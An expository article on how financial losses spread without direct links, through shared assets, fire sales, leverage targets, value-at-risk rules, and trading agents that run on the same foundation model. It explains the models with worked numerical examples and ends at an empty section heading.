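# Common Exposures and Correlated Behaviour: How Losses Spread Without Direct Links

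## How losses can spread between parties that have no ties

Financial contagion is the spread of losses from one institution, market or country to others. In the usual example, a bank fails, the banks that lent to it lose money, and some of them fail in turn. But losses can also spread between banks and funds that have never dealt with each other, because they own the same assets or manage their risks by the same method. In a newer case, separate firms may run their trading software on the same underlying AI model, and the software may then make the same trade at the same moment.

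*Understanding Financial Contagion* (Caccioli, 2025), a review of network models, separates direct contagion, which needs an explicit relationship such as a loan, from indirect contagion, which works through shared investments. A small example with invented numbers shows how losses can arise without a loan.

### Two banks and one bond

Bank A and Bank B have lent each other nothing. Each owns assets worth 100, of which 40 is in the same corporate bond and 60 is in loans to customers in its own region. Each owes 90 to depositors and other creditors. A bank's balance sheet lists what it owns and what it owes. The difference is its equity, which belongs to the shareholders and is 10 for each bank. A bank's debts do not shrink when its assets do, so equity absorbs losses first, and a bank whose losses exceed its equity is insolvent. Leverage is assets divided by equity, so both banks have a leverage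 of 10. At a leverage of λ, a 1% fall in the value of the assets reduces equity by λ%.

Suppose the company that issued the bond reports bad results and the bond's price drops by 5%. Both banks mark to market, which means they record the bond at its current price rather than the price they paid. Each therefore records a loss of 2, equal to 2% of its assets and 20% of its equity, although neither has sold anything. The banks have suffered a common shock, and Bank B would have lost the same 2 if Bank A had never existed.

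Suppose instead that the company stays healthy, but customers in Bank A's region default and the bank loses 2 on its loans. Its equity falls to 8 and its leverage rises to 12.25. To bring its leverage back to 10, it has to cut its assets to 80, so it sells 18 of the bond and uses the proceeds to repay debt. The effect on the bond's price depends on price impact, which is the change in price for a given amount bought or sold. If 18 is a large amount for this market and the price falls by 5%, Bank B's bonds are then worth 38. A forced sale large or fast enough to push the price down like this is called a fire sale.

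| | Bond | Loans | Debts | Equity | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either bank at the start | 40 | 60 | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| Bank A after its loan losses | 40 | 58 | 90 | 8 | 12.25 |
| Bank A after selling, at the old price | 22 | 58 | 72 | 8 | 10 |
| Bank B after the price falls | 38 | 60 | 90 | 8 | 12.25 |

Bank B's accounts would look exactly the same if the company's bad results had caused the loss, so nobody could tell from them that the cause was Bank A's sale. Without that sale, Bank B would have lost nothing. If Bank B has the same leverage target, it must now sell 18 as well. Bank A has lost 1.1 on the bonds it kept, which puts it above its target again and forces it to sell about 10 more.

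*Indirect contagion* (Clerc, Giovannini and colleagues, 2016), a paper for the European Systemic Risk Board, describes losses like Bank B's as an externality, a cost that the seller imposes on others and does not bear itself. The holders would all be better off if none of them sold, but an agreement among so many is hard to arrange, and any holder that waits may be left with a bond that everybody else has sold. Sometimes the seller has no choice, because it has run short of cash or because a lender wants more collateral for a loan secured on the bond. The sale would hardly move the price in a busy market. The damage is worst when many holders try to sell at once in a thinly traded market.

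The remaining route can start without any loss. Suppose both banks measure the bond's risk with the same software and apply the same limit. After two weeks of unusually wide swings, the price is back where it began, but the measured risk has passed the limit, and both banks have to sell 18 on the same morning, for a total of 36. If price impact is proportional to the amount sold, the price falls by 10%, and each bank loses 2.2 on the bonds it keeps and gets a poor price for the bonds it sells. A method of measuring risk that many institutions share is called a uniform risk model. Without Bank A, Bank B would still have sold, but at a better price. The shared rule makes the banks sell at the same time, but those sales cause losses only if the market is thin.

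These routes can easily combine. Caccioli, Barucca and Kobayashi (2017), in *Network models of financial systemic risk*, describe a sequence in which a widely held asset loses value and damages all its holders at once. Those that no longer meet their minimum capital ratio have to sell, and their sales lower prices for everyone else. Afterwards, it may be very hard to say how much of any one bank's loss came from the initial shock and how much from the sales forced by the shared capital rule.

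How far losses spread depends heavily on leverage. US sub-prime mortgage credit totalled $1 trillion in 2007 and set off a global crisis, while the dot-com crash of 2000 destroyed $8 trillion of wealth and did not. Clerc and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that sub-prime losses fell mainly on highly leveraged intermediaries, which then sold assets to cut their leverage, while dot-com losses fell mainly on households that had not borrowed to invest. The two episodes differ in many other ways, so the comparison is more an illustration of the argument than a test of it. Clerc and colleagues also describe a channel that the example leaves out, in which bad news or a rumour about one firm can make investors pull back from others before any assets are sold.

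### Losses that travel along a loan

Direct contagion requires a contract between the parties. The standard model, a default cascade, holds the loans between banks fixed and begins with one bank in default. Each of its lenders writes off the loan, in full in the harshest version, and takes the loss out of its own equity. A lender with too little equity also defaults, and the process repeats with its lenders until a round produces no new default. In the version by the economists Gai and Kapadia, which Caccioli works through, each bank spreads its interbank lending evenly over its borrowers. It therefore defaults once the fraction of its borrowers in default exceeds its equity divided by its interbank loans. A bank with equity of 10 and interbank loans of 40 defaults when one of its three borrowers does, but if it had ten borrowers, three would have to default.

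In this model, more lending relationships do not always make the system safer. When banks have very few links, a failure stays local because it has too few paths to spread. When they have very many, each loan is too small for a default to bring down the lender. Between these extremes, a failure can spread through a large part of the network. Near the upper end of that range, cascades are rare, but one that takes hold brings down almost the entire network.

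Other versions relax the harsh assumptions. In Eisenberg and Noe's procedure, which Caccioli and colleagues describe, a failed bank pays its creditors as much as it can, in proportion to what it owes each of them. In another family of models, a lender marks down its loan as soon as the borrower weakens, without waiting for a default.

Bank B knows to whom it has lent and can cap the amount, but it often will not know who else owns the bond it holds, how indebted those owners are or what would make them sell. A default at first hits only the failed bank's creditors, whereas a fall in the bond's price hits every holder at once. According to Caccioli, researchers who have run models of default cascades on real interbank data have typically found little contagion. He treats this as a puzzle, given how much alarm a failing bank causes, and offers two explanations. One is that distress can spread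 before anyone defaults. The other is that loans are only one channel of contagion, and losses can also spread through overlapping portfolios, where different institutions hold the same assets.

### What counts as contagion

Economists disagree about how much of this should be called contagion. Forbes (2012), in *The "Big C"*, surveys research on international crises and finds that most economists would exclude a major global shock, such as a jump in commodity prices, even if it makes markets fall everywhere. There is little agreement beyond that. De Bandt and Hartmann (2000), in *Systemic Risk*, reserve the term for trouble that spreads in sequence from one institution or market to the next, causing a sound bank to fail or a market to crash when it would otherwise have held up. They count simultaneous losses from a wide shock as part of systemic risk in a broad sense, but not as contagion.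 Montagna, Torri and Covi (2020) likewise treat correlated exposures and contagion as separate sources of systemic risk.

Masson (1998), in *Contagion*, defines the term even more strictly, finding true contagion only in models with multiple equilibria, roughly those in which a panic can occur because people expect it. According to Forbes, policymakers tend to use the word more broadly, for almost any crisis that reaches their country from another. She also adopts a broad definition.

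The difference between a chain of failures and a common shock matters for policy. De Bandt and Hartmann point out that an authority that catches a chain of failures early could stop it with an emergency loan to a single bank, while a shock to everybody calls for measures aimed at the whole economy or market. They also acknowledge that the two can occur together in a real crisis, since a recession weakens many banks and makes it more likely that one failure will spread. It is also hard to tell them apart in the data. Forbes and Rigobon (1999), in *No Contagion, Only Interdependence*, corrected a statistical bias in the usual test and found that the apparent contagion in three well-known crises almost vanished.

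Contagion here means the transmission of losses or errors between parties. It is direct when losses or errors pass along a tie between two parties, and indirect when losses pass through something both share, usually the price of an asset. A common shock is not contagion, however many parties it hits. A shared rule that makes several parties sell becomes contagion only when their sales move a price on which another party depends. A loss counts even if nobody fails, which is a looser standard than De Bandt and Hartmann's.

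### Trading agents that run on one model

In AI, a shared foundation model closely resembles the shared rule. A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains once on broad data and that many separate products then use. Users steer it with a prompt, which is text containing instructions and the material to work on, such as a news report or a list of holdings. An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as placing orders, as well as answering questions.

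*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a more demanding test. An agent must work with little supervision, pursue a broad goal through several steps, be able to change things outside the conversation, and handle instructions that leave the details open. Nearly all of the 30 prominent agents documented relied on three model families, GPT, Claude and Gemini, which shows that many products can depend on a few models. The index leaves out agents built for a single specialised field, so it doesn't show which models trading firms use.

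If two trading agents at different firms run on the same model, they share the tendencies it acquired in training. When both receive news that a chipmaker has cut its sales forecast, both may therefore place an order to sell, even though they exchange no messages. They may also act differently, because the firms will have written different prompts and hold different portfolios, and the output of such models usually involves some randomness. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, lists correlated signals and simultaneous exits among agents on similar models as plausible risks, not as demonstrated effects.

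Some evidence comes from live prices. Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms*, gave 200 agents simulated accounts of $100,000 each to trade at real US market prices from 1 to 9 October 2026. Agents in some groups of ten could read one another's posts or notes, while others worked in isolation. All ten isolated agents on Anthropic's Opus 5.5 bought shares in the chipmaker TSMC, five of them at the same price in the same second, at the market's opening.

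These ten agents had the same written brief and tools as well as the same model, and they delegated their research to helper agents that ran on a common set of models. But the isolated agents in the other model families had the same brief and research models, and only five of ten on DeepSeek's model and two of ten on xAI's Grok bought the stock. This suggests that the model making the decisions was part of the cause, though one isolated group per family is too few to estimate how large a part.

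A shared bond can pass losses from one holder to another through its price, as when Bank A's sale made Bank B poorer. Sharing a model does not in itself pass losses between its users. The simulated orders did not move prices, so if one of the ten Opus agents had been removed, the other nine would presumably have bought the same shares at the same price. But because the agents shared a model, all ten accounts were filled with the same stock, and a later fall in that stock would hit all of them, just as the company's bad results hit both banks. If the orders had been real and large, a common tendency to sell could also have led the agents to sell at the same time, and their sales would then have passed losses between them by lowering the price.

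These effects are hard to separate in an actual market because agents that never communicate still trade at prices that other agents have moved. *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (2026) simulates a market of 15 agents, with five on each of three small models in its mixed condition. The agents learn nothing about one another's identity or reasoning, but they act in turn, so earlier trades can change the market that later agents face. The paper therefore does not assume that the agents are statistically independent. The simulation also includes standing orders that are large relative to any order the agents may submit. These probably keep the influence of earlier trades small, but a real market may not have them.

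A shared model can do harm without a fire sale, or even a common asset. Two lenders that screen applicants with the same model, for example, might turn away the same creditworthy borrowers. In a market, a shared model may do harm just by leaving a price wrong. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) considers agents that all observe the same market price and whose trades together determine the next one. Unrelated mistakes tend to cancel out, but if the agents all fail to correct the price in the same way, a gap between price and true value persists. Anyone who trades at that price is exposed to the gap, including investors who use no AI.

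## Models of shared assets and forced sales

When Bank A sold its bonds, Bank B lost money without having dealt with Bank A. Economists and physicists have built this mechanism into formal models, which differ mainly in what makes a bank sell. In some models a bank sells after breaching a capital rule, in others only once it is insolvent, and in others after any loss. This choice strongly affects how far a small loss spreads.

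### A capital rule and one common asset

Cifuentes, Ferrucci and Shin (2005), in *Liquidity risk and contagion*, added a market price to a network of interbank loans. Each bank in their model holds loans to other banks, a liquid asset whose price never changes, and an illiquid asset whose price falls when banks sell it. Each bank's equity must be at least a fixed percentage of the value of its assets other than cash, so a bank that has fallen below the minimum can comply by selling assets for cash.

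Such a rule limits leverage. With a minimum of 7%, a bank's assets can be at most 14.3 times its equity. If a bank with assets of 100 and equity of 7 loses 1, its remaining equity of 6 allows assets of only 85.7, so it has to sell 13.3 of its remaining 99. It sells the liquid asset first and then as little of the illiquid asset as it can. If no sale is large enough to meet the minimum, it sells everything.

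The price of the illiquid asset starts at 1 and follows the rule p = e^(−αS), where S is the total amount that all banks have sold and α measures how thin the market is. A shock that lowers the price can start a spiral, in which each round of forced sales lowers the price again and forces more sales. The spiral stops at a price where the banks' forced sales are exactly enough to produce that price. No spiral begins if the forced sales at each price are too small to push the price any lower.

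Cifuentes and colleagues simulated ten identical banks, each with 70 in the two assets and 30 in loans to other banks. They made one bank fail with assets exactly equal to its debts, so its creditors would lose nothing as long as its assets kept their price. No other bank failed when the price was fixed, but when it could fall and banks held few liquid assets, the sale of one bank's assets could bring down all ten. This could happen even if the banks had lent each other nothing, although they then needed fewer liquid assets to prevent it.

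In another experiment, the creditors of the failed bank faced an initial loss of 30%. If the bank had only one creditor, that creditor failed too, and only its assets came onto the market. If the bank had two or three creditors, none failed at first, but all had to sell assets to meet the capital rule. Together they sold more than the single creditor had, and the lower price caused more failures later. With five or more creditors, each creditor's loss was small enough to cover by selling only liquid assets. Although the initial loss spread through loans, most of the damage came from the fall in price. Cifuentes and colleagues estimate that, without price effects, the initial loss would have to be at least four times the failed bank's assets to produce a similar pattern, which they consider implausible.

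The sales come from a rule meant to keep each bank safe. The British authorities suspended a similar rule for several weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It required life insurers to show they could survive a further 25% fall in the market. Cifuentes and colleagues' model leaves out the risks that capital rules deter banks from taking, so they do not conclude that the rules are a mistake. They find that extra liquid assets can sometimes prevent contagion where extra capital can't, because a forced sale in a market with very few buyers can wipe out even a large capital cushion.

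### A network of banks and assets

In a model with one common asset, every bank is exposed to every other bank's sales, but real portfolios overlap only in part. Bank A may share a bond with Bank B, which shares a property fund with Bank C, while Banks A and C hold no asset in common. *Stability analysis of financial contagion due to overlapping portfolios* (Caccioli, Shrestha and colleagues, 2012) represents these overlaps as a network that links each bank to the assets it holds. The network includes no loans between banks.

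The simulation begins when one bank fails or one asset falls in price. At each step, any bank whose losses exceed its initial equity is insolvent and sells its whole portfolio. If the fraction of an asset that banks have sold is x, its price is e^(−αx) times its starting price. Caccioli and colleagues set α at 1.0536, so that selling 10% of an asset lowers its price by 10% and selling all of it lowers the price by 65%. The remaining banks revalue their portfolios, and the process repeats until no more banks fail.

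Each bank divides its investments equally among its assets and has a leverage of 20, counting only assets that can lose value. A bank with five assets therefore has four times its equity in each, so a fall of more than 25% in one price wipes out its equity. Such a fall requires a sale of 27% of the asset. A single failed bank of the same kind will sell that much only if the asset has no more than three holders.

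Whether a cascade continues depends on how many further failures each failure causes. The mathematics goes back to Galton and Watson's nineteenth-century work on the survival of family names, in which a line averaging fewer than one child per person is certain to die out. Because banks differ, Caccioli and colleagues sort them into types by the number of assets they hold, then build a matrix of the average number of failures of each type that one failure of any given type would cause. Once the mix of failing banks has settled, the expected number of failures is multiplied each round by the matrix's largest eigenvalue. Cascades stay small if this eigenvalue is below 1, but if it is above 1, a single failure has some chance of spreading through a large part of the system.

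When all banks hold the same number of assets, the matrix reduces to one number that can be calculated by hand. The table shows the calculation for a system with random links and as many assets as banks.

| Assets per bank | Fall in one price that ruins a bank | Further failures per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 |
| 2 | 10% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 15% | 4.9 |
| 4 | 20% | 2.9 |
| 5 | 25% | 0.8 |
| 6 | 30% | 0.1 |

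A bank that holds only one asset cannot spread its losses through another. When banks hold two to four assets each, their portfolios overlap enough to spread losses and are concentrated enough for one bad asset to ruin a bank. When they hold five or more, a bank can survive the collapse of most of its neighbours, and it owns too little of each asset for its sales to do much harm.

Caccioli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of 10,000 banks that held different numbers of assets. They lowered the price of one random asset by 35% and counted a cascade as system-wide if more than 5% of banks failed. Such cascades occurred only between a lower and an upper level of average diversification. Just below the upper level, they were rare but caused almost every bank to fail, as in the models of default cascades along loans. The range was wider than the one calculated from the eigenvalue,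 partly because that calculation treats failures one at a time and so omits banks that could survive either of two failures but not both.

The model also has a leverage threshold of about 12, below which system-wide cascades did not occur at any level of diversification. This threshold depends on the assumed price rule and would be lower in a thinner market, so it is not a guide to how much leverage a regulator should allow. A higher ratio of banks to assets helps cascades start by connecting sparse portfolios, but it also helps stop them by leaving each bank with a smaller share of each asset.

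### Selling to restore a leverage target

Caccioli and colleagues assume that a crisis moves too fast for banks to adjust, so the banks in this network do nothing until they are insolvent. Greenwood, Landier and Thesmar (2012), in *Vulnerable Banks*, instead assume that a bank responds to any loss by selling enough assets to return to its previous leverage. They rely on evidence from Adrian and Shin that commercial banks keep their leverage constant, while investment banks adjust more than constant leverage would require. Under the same rule, a bank that makes a gain borrows to buy more assets, which amplifies price rises too.

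The two banks from the earlier example show how losses build up. Each again has assets of 100, equity of 10 and a leverage target of 10, but both now hold only one asset, which they have in common. The market is deep enough that a sale of 18 lowers the price by only 1%, and price impact is proportional to the amount sold. A fraud costs Bank A 2. As before, it must sell 18 to return to its target, and the price falls by 1%. Bank B loses 1 and must sell 9. Bank A loses 0.8 on the 80 it kept and must sell another 7.2. These two sales total 16.2 and lower the price by a further 0.9%.

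| Round | Price fall | Bank A loses | Bank A then sells | Bank B loses | Bank B then sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00% | 0.80 | 7.20 | 1.00 | 9.00 |
| 2 | 0.90% | 0.65 | 5.83 | 0.81 | 7.29 |
| 3 | 0.73% | 0.48 | 4.30 | 0.60 | 5.37 |
| 4 | 0.54% | 0.33 | 2.94 | 0.41 | 3.67 |

By the tenth round, the price is falling by only 0.03% per round. The total fall is about 4% and costs the two banks 6.3, roughly three times the loss from the fraud. Bank B ends with equity of about 6.5.

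Each price fall equals the one before multiplied by three numbers: the target ratio of debt to equity, the price fall per unit sold, and the banks' combined holdings. Here the product starts at 9 × (1%/18) × 180, or 0.9, which is below 1, so the falls shrink from the start. In a market half as deep, where a sale of 18 lowers the price by 2%, the product starts at 1.8, and the price falls by 2%, then 3.6%, then 5.2%. These falls also shrink to nothing eventually, because the banks have less left to sell in each round, but by then their combined equity has dropped from 18 to about 1.7.

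Passive banks would not have sold anything after a fraud of 2. A fraud of 11 would have made Bank A insolvent, and the sale of its remaining assets of 89 would have lowered the price by 4.9%. A passive Bank B would then have kept equity of 5.1. If Bank B had followed a leverage target instead, it would have sold assets, pushed down the price of its own holdings, and ended with equity of about 3.5.

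Leverage targeting is similarly destabilising in the larger network. According to the 2017 review by Caccioli and colleagues, the published version of the bank-asset model includes banks that close some or all of the gap to their leverage target at each step. Each bank sells early to reduce its own risk, but together these sales cause cascades under a much wider range of conditions. The review also describes a model by Cont and Schaanning, in which banks follow an intermediate rule. They absorb losses without selling until they breach a leverage limit, and then sell enough to get some way below it.

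Greenwood and colleagues write one round of leverage targeting for any number of banks and assets as a single formula:

R₂ = M L M′ B A₁ R₁

The terms apply from right to left, beginning with the shock.

| Term | Meaning | In the two-bank example |
|---|---|---|
| R₁ | Each bank's return on its assets from the shock | −2% for Bank A, 0 for Bank B |
| A₁ | Each bank's total assets | 100 each |
| B | Each bank's target ratio of debt to equity | 9 each |
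| M′ | Adds up the sales of all banks, asset by asset | 18 of the common asset |
| L | Price change per unit sold, for each asset | 1%/18 |
| M | Share of each asset in each bank's portfolio | 100% each |
| R₂ | Each bank's return on its assets from the forced sales | −1% each |

B is debt divided by equity, so it is one less than leverage, which is assets divided by equity. M′ is M with its rows and columns exchanged. M appears twice because a bank's portfolio determines both what it sells and how much it loses when prices fall.

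Greenwood and colleagues stop after one round, which suits this example because repeating the formula unchanged would produce the same price fall forever. In the second round, each bank would lose 1% of 100 and sell 9, and the total sales of 18 would lower the price by another 1%. The falls of 1%, 0.9% and 0.73% appear only if A₁ shrinks as the banks sell.

The formula separates the losses a bank causes from the losses it suffers. A bank's contribution to others' losses is the product of its size, its leverage, the shock it receives and its connectedness. Connectedness is high if the bank holds illiquid assets that other banks also own in large amounts. A bank's vulnerability to others' sales depends on its own leverage and on which assets they sell. A small, heavily indebted bank can therefore be very vulnerable but do little harm to others.

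### How diversification can hurt the system

A bank that spreads its investments over more assets is less exposed to trouble in any one of them. But if all banks diversify in the same way, they hold the same portfolio. Suppose two banks, each with assets of 100 and equity of 10, can invest in two assets whose losses are independent. Each asset has a 60% chance of losing nothing, a 30% chance of losing 6% and a 10% chance of losing 15%.

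If two banks each put all their money into a different asset, each fails only when its own asset loses 15%. If both divide their money equally between the two assets, a loss of 15% on one and 6% on the other costs each bank 10.5% of its money, and both fail. Dividing the money lowers each bank's chance of failing from 10% to 7%, but the banks now always fail together, so the chance that both fail rises from 1% to 7%. These joint failures come from a common shock and don't require forced sales, though any forced sales would add to the damage.

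The result depends on the size of the losses, as the other rows of the table show.

| Possible losses on each asset | A given bank fails: different assets | A given bank fails: same mix | Both fail: different assets | Both fail: same mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% or 15% | 10% | 7% | 1% | 7% |
| 4% or 15% | 10% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 6% or 25% | 10% | 19% | 1% | 19% |

With a smaller loss of 4%, diversification makes each bank much safer without harming the system. With a larger loss of 25%, half the loss is enough to ruin a bank, so diversification is worse for everyone. Holding the same mix can never make a double failure less likely, because if both assets lose more than 10%, so does any combination of them. Whether that matters depends on how much more harm two simultaneous failures do than two separate ones. In the first row, holding the same mix also reduces the chance of at least one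 failure from 19% to 7%.

In the bank-asset network, more diversification does harm only over part of its range, near the lower threshold, where it connects banks that had little in common. In simulations by Caccioli and colleagues, system-wide cascades disappear once diversification is high enough, although their abstract states that too much diversification makes contagion worse. Below the leverage threshold, more diversification does not cause system-wide cascades.

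The claim that highly diversified banks are safe assumes that they do not respond to diversification by borrowing more. In a model by Corsi and colleagues, which the 2017 review summarises, banks maximise profit within a limit on measured risk. As diversification increases in that model, prices go from stable to a series of bubbles and crashes, probably because diversification lowers a portfolio's measured risk and so allows more borrowing under the same limit.

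The effect of shared portfolios also depends on which asset takes the initial loss. Greenwood and colleagues compare banks that each hold a separate asset with banks that all hold the same mix. Suppose there are two equal banks and two assets, one so liquid that sales never move its price. If the illiquid asset takes the loss, a bank that specialises in it has nothing else to sell. Two mixed banks would make half of their sales in the liquid asset, which would halve the losses from forced sales. If the liquid asset takes the loss, the specialised bank can sell it without moving its price, whereas two mixed banks would also sell some of the unaffected illiquid asset and push down its price. Shared portfolios therefore reduce the spread of losses when the assets most likely to suffer large shocks are also the hardest to sell, and increase it when they are the easiest.

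### Unequal banks

Real banking systems have a few very large banks and many small ones, and some banks hold far more kinds of assets than others. Banwo, Caccioli and colleagues (2017) added these differences to the bank-asset network in *The effect of heterogeneity on financial contagion due to overlapping portfolios*. They changed one feature at a time and ran 1,000 simulations with 1,000 banks and 1,000 assets. The banks again stayed passive until they failed.

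In the first set of simulations by Banwo and colleagues, all banks were the same size, but a few held many assets and most held only a few. When a random bank failed, cascades occurred over a wider range of average diversification than when banks were similarly diversified. A specialised bank owns a large part of each asset it holds, so its failure moves prices more. The range was widest when the first bank to fail was among the 5% most specialised, which Banwo and colleagues call "too specialised to fail". In loan networks, by contrast, unequal numbers of links tend to protect the system against random failures, and the danger comes from the best-connected banks. A regulator who looked only at loans could therefore miss the banks that do the most damage through prices.

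Unequal popularity among assets had the opposite effect. When a few assets had many holders and most had few, a random failure was less likely to involve a widely held asset, so cascades were rarer. A shock to one of the most widely held assets still made a cascade more likely.

Unequal size made the system somewhat less stable, especially when one of the largest banks failed first. By contrast, Greenwood and colleagues find that splitting a large bank into smaller ones with the same leverage and mix of assets leaves total losses unchanged. The results differ because they assume different selling rules and shocks. When banks follow leverage targets and the price of an asset falls, ten small banks together sell exactly as much as one large bank with the same portfolio. When banks sell only after failing and the shock is the failure of a single bank, the amount sold depends on that bank's size.

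Banwo and colleagues also tried giving the same amount of extra capital to different groups of banks. When average diversification was high, extra capital for the most specialised 5% prevented more cascades than extra capital for a random 5%. Extra capital for the largest 5% did no better than a random choice. The system was also more stable when specialised banks held the most widely held assets, because no single bank then owned a large share of the assets it would have to sell.

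### How much depends on the assumptions

None of these models lets banks change their portfolios before a crisis. Banks that expect fire sales might avoid assets that everyone else holds, and Banwo and colleagues cite a 2011 model by Wagner in which investors choose different portfolios for that reason. How far this happens in practice is an empirical question that models with fixed portfolios can't answer. They are better suited to tracing the effects of a given set of holdings in a crisis than to predicting which holdings banks will choose.

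The selling rules are also mechanical. Under Greenwood and colleagues' formula, a bank sells the same proportion of everything it owns. Cifuentes and colleagues instead have banks sell liquid assets first, which causes smaller price falls as long as those assets last. Greenwood and colleagues' formula can also require a bank to sell more than it has. If Bank A had lost 11, for example, it would have to sell 99 when it had only 89 left. For large shocks, Greenwood and colleagues therefore cap each bank's sales at its remaining assets.

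A bank could avoid the sale by raising new equity. After its loss of 2, Bank A could return to a leverage of 10 by issuing 1.8 of new shares and using the money to repay debt, instead of selling 18 of assets. Cifuentes and colleagues exclude this option because raising equity under stress may be slow, expensive or impossible. Greenwood and colleagues argue that their analysis would change little if banks always combined sales and new equity in fixed proportions. The form of the calculation would stay the same, but the amounts would change. If Bank A had issued 0.9 of new shares, it would have sold only 9 of assets, and the first fall in price would have been half as large.

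The models represent outside buyers only as a fixed relationship between the amount sold and the price. In the network of Banwo and colleagues, for example, the failed banks sell only to buyers outside the banking system. These buyers never run out of money, and they never step in because an asset has become cheap. Leaving out bargain buyers matters because a fund with no debts could buy the common asset from Banks A and B and end the spiral early. In *Vulnerable banks*, the published version of their paper, Greenwood, Landier and Thesmar (2015) state explicitly that sales depress prices if potential buyers are limited.

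Acharya, Shin and Yorulmazer's *Fire Sales, Foreign Entry, and Bank Liquidity* models a market in which outsiders are less skilled than banks at using banking assets but may enter once prices are low enough. Their entry limits the fall in prices. But banks hold liquid assets partly in the hope of buying cheaply in a crisis, and the prospect of competition from outsiders gives them less reason to hold those assets.

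Caccioli and colleagues note that in normal trading the price impact of a large order grows roughly with the square root of its size, so an order four times as large moves the price only twice as much. They chose a steeper price rule for their model because buyers have no time to return between sales in a crisis. They report that other choices leave the general pattern intact, but the thresholds for leverage and diversification depend on the rule. To calculate how much a particular banking system would lose, a researcher needs to know both the price rule and what each bank holds.

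## Models of uniform risk rules

In most models of fire sales, a bank sells because it has lost money. A shared limit on measured risk can force sales without any loss, as it did for Banks A and B after two weeks of wide price swings. Many institutions estimate risk from recent price movements, so those sales can raise measured risk again and force more selling.

### Value at risk and the volatility spiral

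The best-known measure of this kind is value at risk, the smallest loss that a portfolio has at most a given probability of exceeding over a given period. A fund with a one-day value at risk of 2.3 at the 99% level should lose more than 2.3 on about one trading day in a hundred.

Value at risk grows with the size of the position and with volatility, the standard deviation of price changes. If price changes follow a normal distribution, one-day value at risk at the 99% level is about 2.33 × volatility × position. A fund that caps its value at risk can therefore hold a position no larger than a fixed risk budget divided by volatility. With a budget of 1 and a daily volatility of 1%, the fund may hold 100. If measured volatility doubles to 2%, it may hold only 50.

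Suppose ten funds each hold 100 worth of the same asset. Every day, they all estimate its variance, which is volatility squared, as 80% of the previous estimate plus 20% of the square of the day's price change. Bad news then lowers the price by 4%. Measured in squared percentage points, the estimated variance rises from 1 to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 16 = 4, so estimated volatility doubles to 2%. Each fund's holding is now worth 96, but at this volatility it may hold only 50, so it sells 46. If each 100 of sales lowers the price by 1%, total sales of 460 lower it by 4.6% the next day, and that fall goes into the next estimate.

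| Day | Price change | Measured volatility | Limit per fund | Each fund then sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.0% | 2.00% | 50.0 | 46.0 |
| 2 | −4.6% | 2.73% | 36.7 | 11.0 |
| 3 | −1.1% | 2.49% | 40.2 | nothing |

The price has dropped 9.4% in total, and more than half of the fall came from the funds' own sales. A 4% rise on the first day would also have doubled measured volatility and forced each fund to sell 54 of its 104. A bank with a leverage target would have bought more after such a gain.

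One reply is that real investors differ in horizon and mandate, so they don't all respond to the same swing. Some funds estimate volatility over months, and some investors have no volatility limit. The example gives a sense of how much these differences could reduce correlated behaviour.

| Funds that follow the rule | Total fall in price |
|---|---|
| One of the ten | 4.4% |
| Five of the ten | 6.2% |
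| All ten, giving the latest day a weight of 6% instead of 20% | 6.4% |
| All ten | 9.4% |

When only one fund follows the rule, its sale barely moves the price and measured volatility starts to fall the next day. Measuring volatility over a longer horizon reduces the damage even when all the funds use the same horizon, because one bad day then changes the estimate less. *Impact of value-at-risk models on market stability* (2017) simulated traders with value-at-risk limits and similarly found that once enough of them reached their limits together, their sales raised volatility and forced others to sell. These cycles were more likely when traders measured volatility over a short horizon.

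### Risk limits in equilibrium

The price impact in the ten-fund example is an assumption. A general equilibrium model instead calculates the price at which investors together want to hold exactly the assets that exist. Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2004) simulated such a market with and without a value-at-risk constraint in *The impact of risk regulation on price dynamics*. With the constraint, prices were lower on average, volatility was higher and liquidity was lower, and these effects were especially strong in crises. Danielsson and colleagues were criticising the assumption behind most risk regulation that returns are exogenous, meaning they do not depend on the trades of the institutions measuring them.

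A standard textbook model helps explain why a constraint can lower prices. An unconstrained investor holds μ/(aσ²) of an asset, where μ is the expected gain, σ is volatility and a is the investor's aversion to risk. A value-at-risk limit caps the holding at B/σ, where B is the risk budget. An investor at the cap holds as much as an unconstrained investor whose risk aversion is μ/(Bσ).

This implied risk aversion rises with the expected gain. Suppose a fall in price doubles the expected gain and leaves volatility unchanged. An unconstrained investor would double its holding, but an investor already at the cap can't buy more. If volatility has also risen, the capped investor has to sell. The price must then fall until someone else is willing to hold the asset.

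In *What Happens When You Regulate Risk?*, Zigrand and Daníelsson also link their results to changes in risk appetite caused by value-at-risk constraints. The institutions in their model differ in wealth, risk preferences and degree of supervision. The constraints amplify price falls and reduce liquidity, but they also make one form of systemic crisis less likely. In *Equilibrium asset pricing with systemic risk*, Daníelsson and Zigrand (2008) use a later model to show that such regulation can lower the systemic risk from excessive leverage while reducing liquidity and making prices move together more. Although they criticise value-at-risk rules, they do not conclude that markets would be safer without them.

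The effect on volatility is also disputed. Leippold, Trojani and Vanini (2006), in *Equilibrium impact of value-at-risk regulation*, find that the regulation can raise or lower share-price volatility when investors differ in their attitudes to risk and investment opportunities change over time. Danielsson and colleagues compare a market that has the constraint with one that doesn't. This tests the effect of limiting measured risk, but the case against uniform rules is about whether firms should all measure risk in the same way.

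Persaud (2000), in *Sending the Herd off the Cliff Edge*, had already argued, without a formal model, that herding and market-sensitive risk management were dangerous in combination. Policymakers were then calling for risk systems that respond to market prices, stronger prudential standards and more transparency. Persaud, who worked at the financial company State Street, objected that market participants herd and, in the short run, struggle to tell sound investments from unsustainable ones. Whether they crowd into an asset by imitating one another or by reacting to the same news, risk limits that respond to its price can then give them a common reason to sell.

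In a magazine version of the essay, Persaud conceded that the same policies would probably do good in the long run. Common standards have a clear advantage because they let supervisors and investors compare firms' risks. If every firm used a private method, each could more easily choose the one that gave the most flattering number.

### A shared blind spot among insurers

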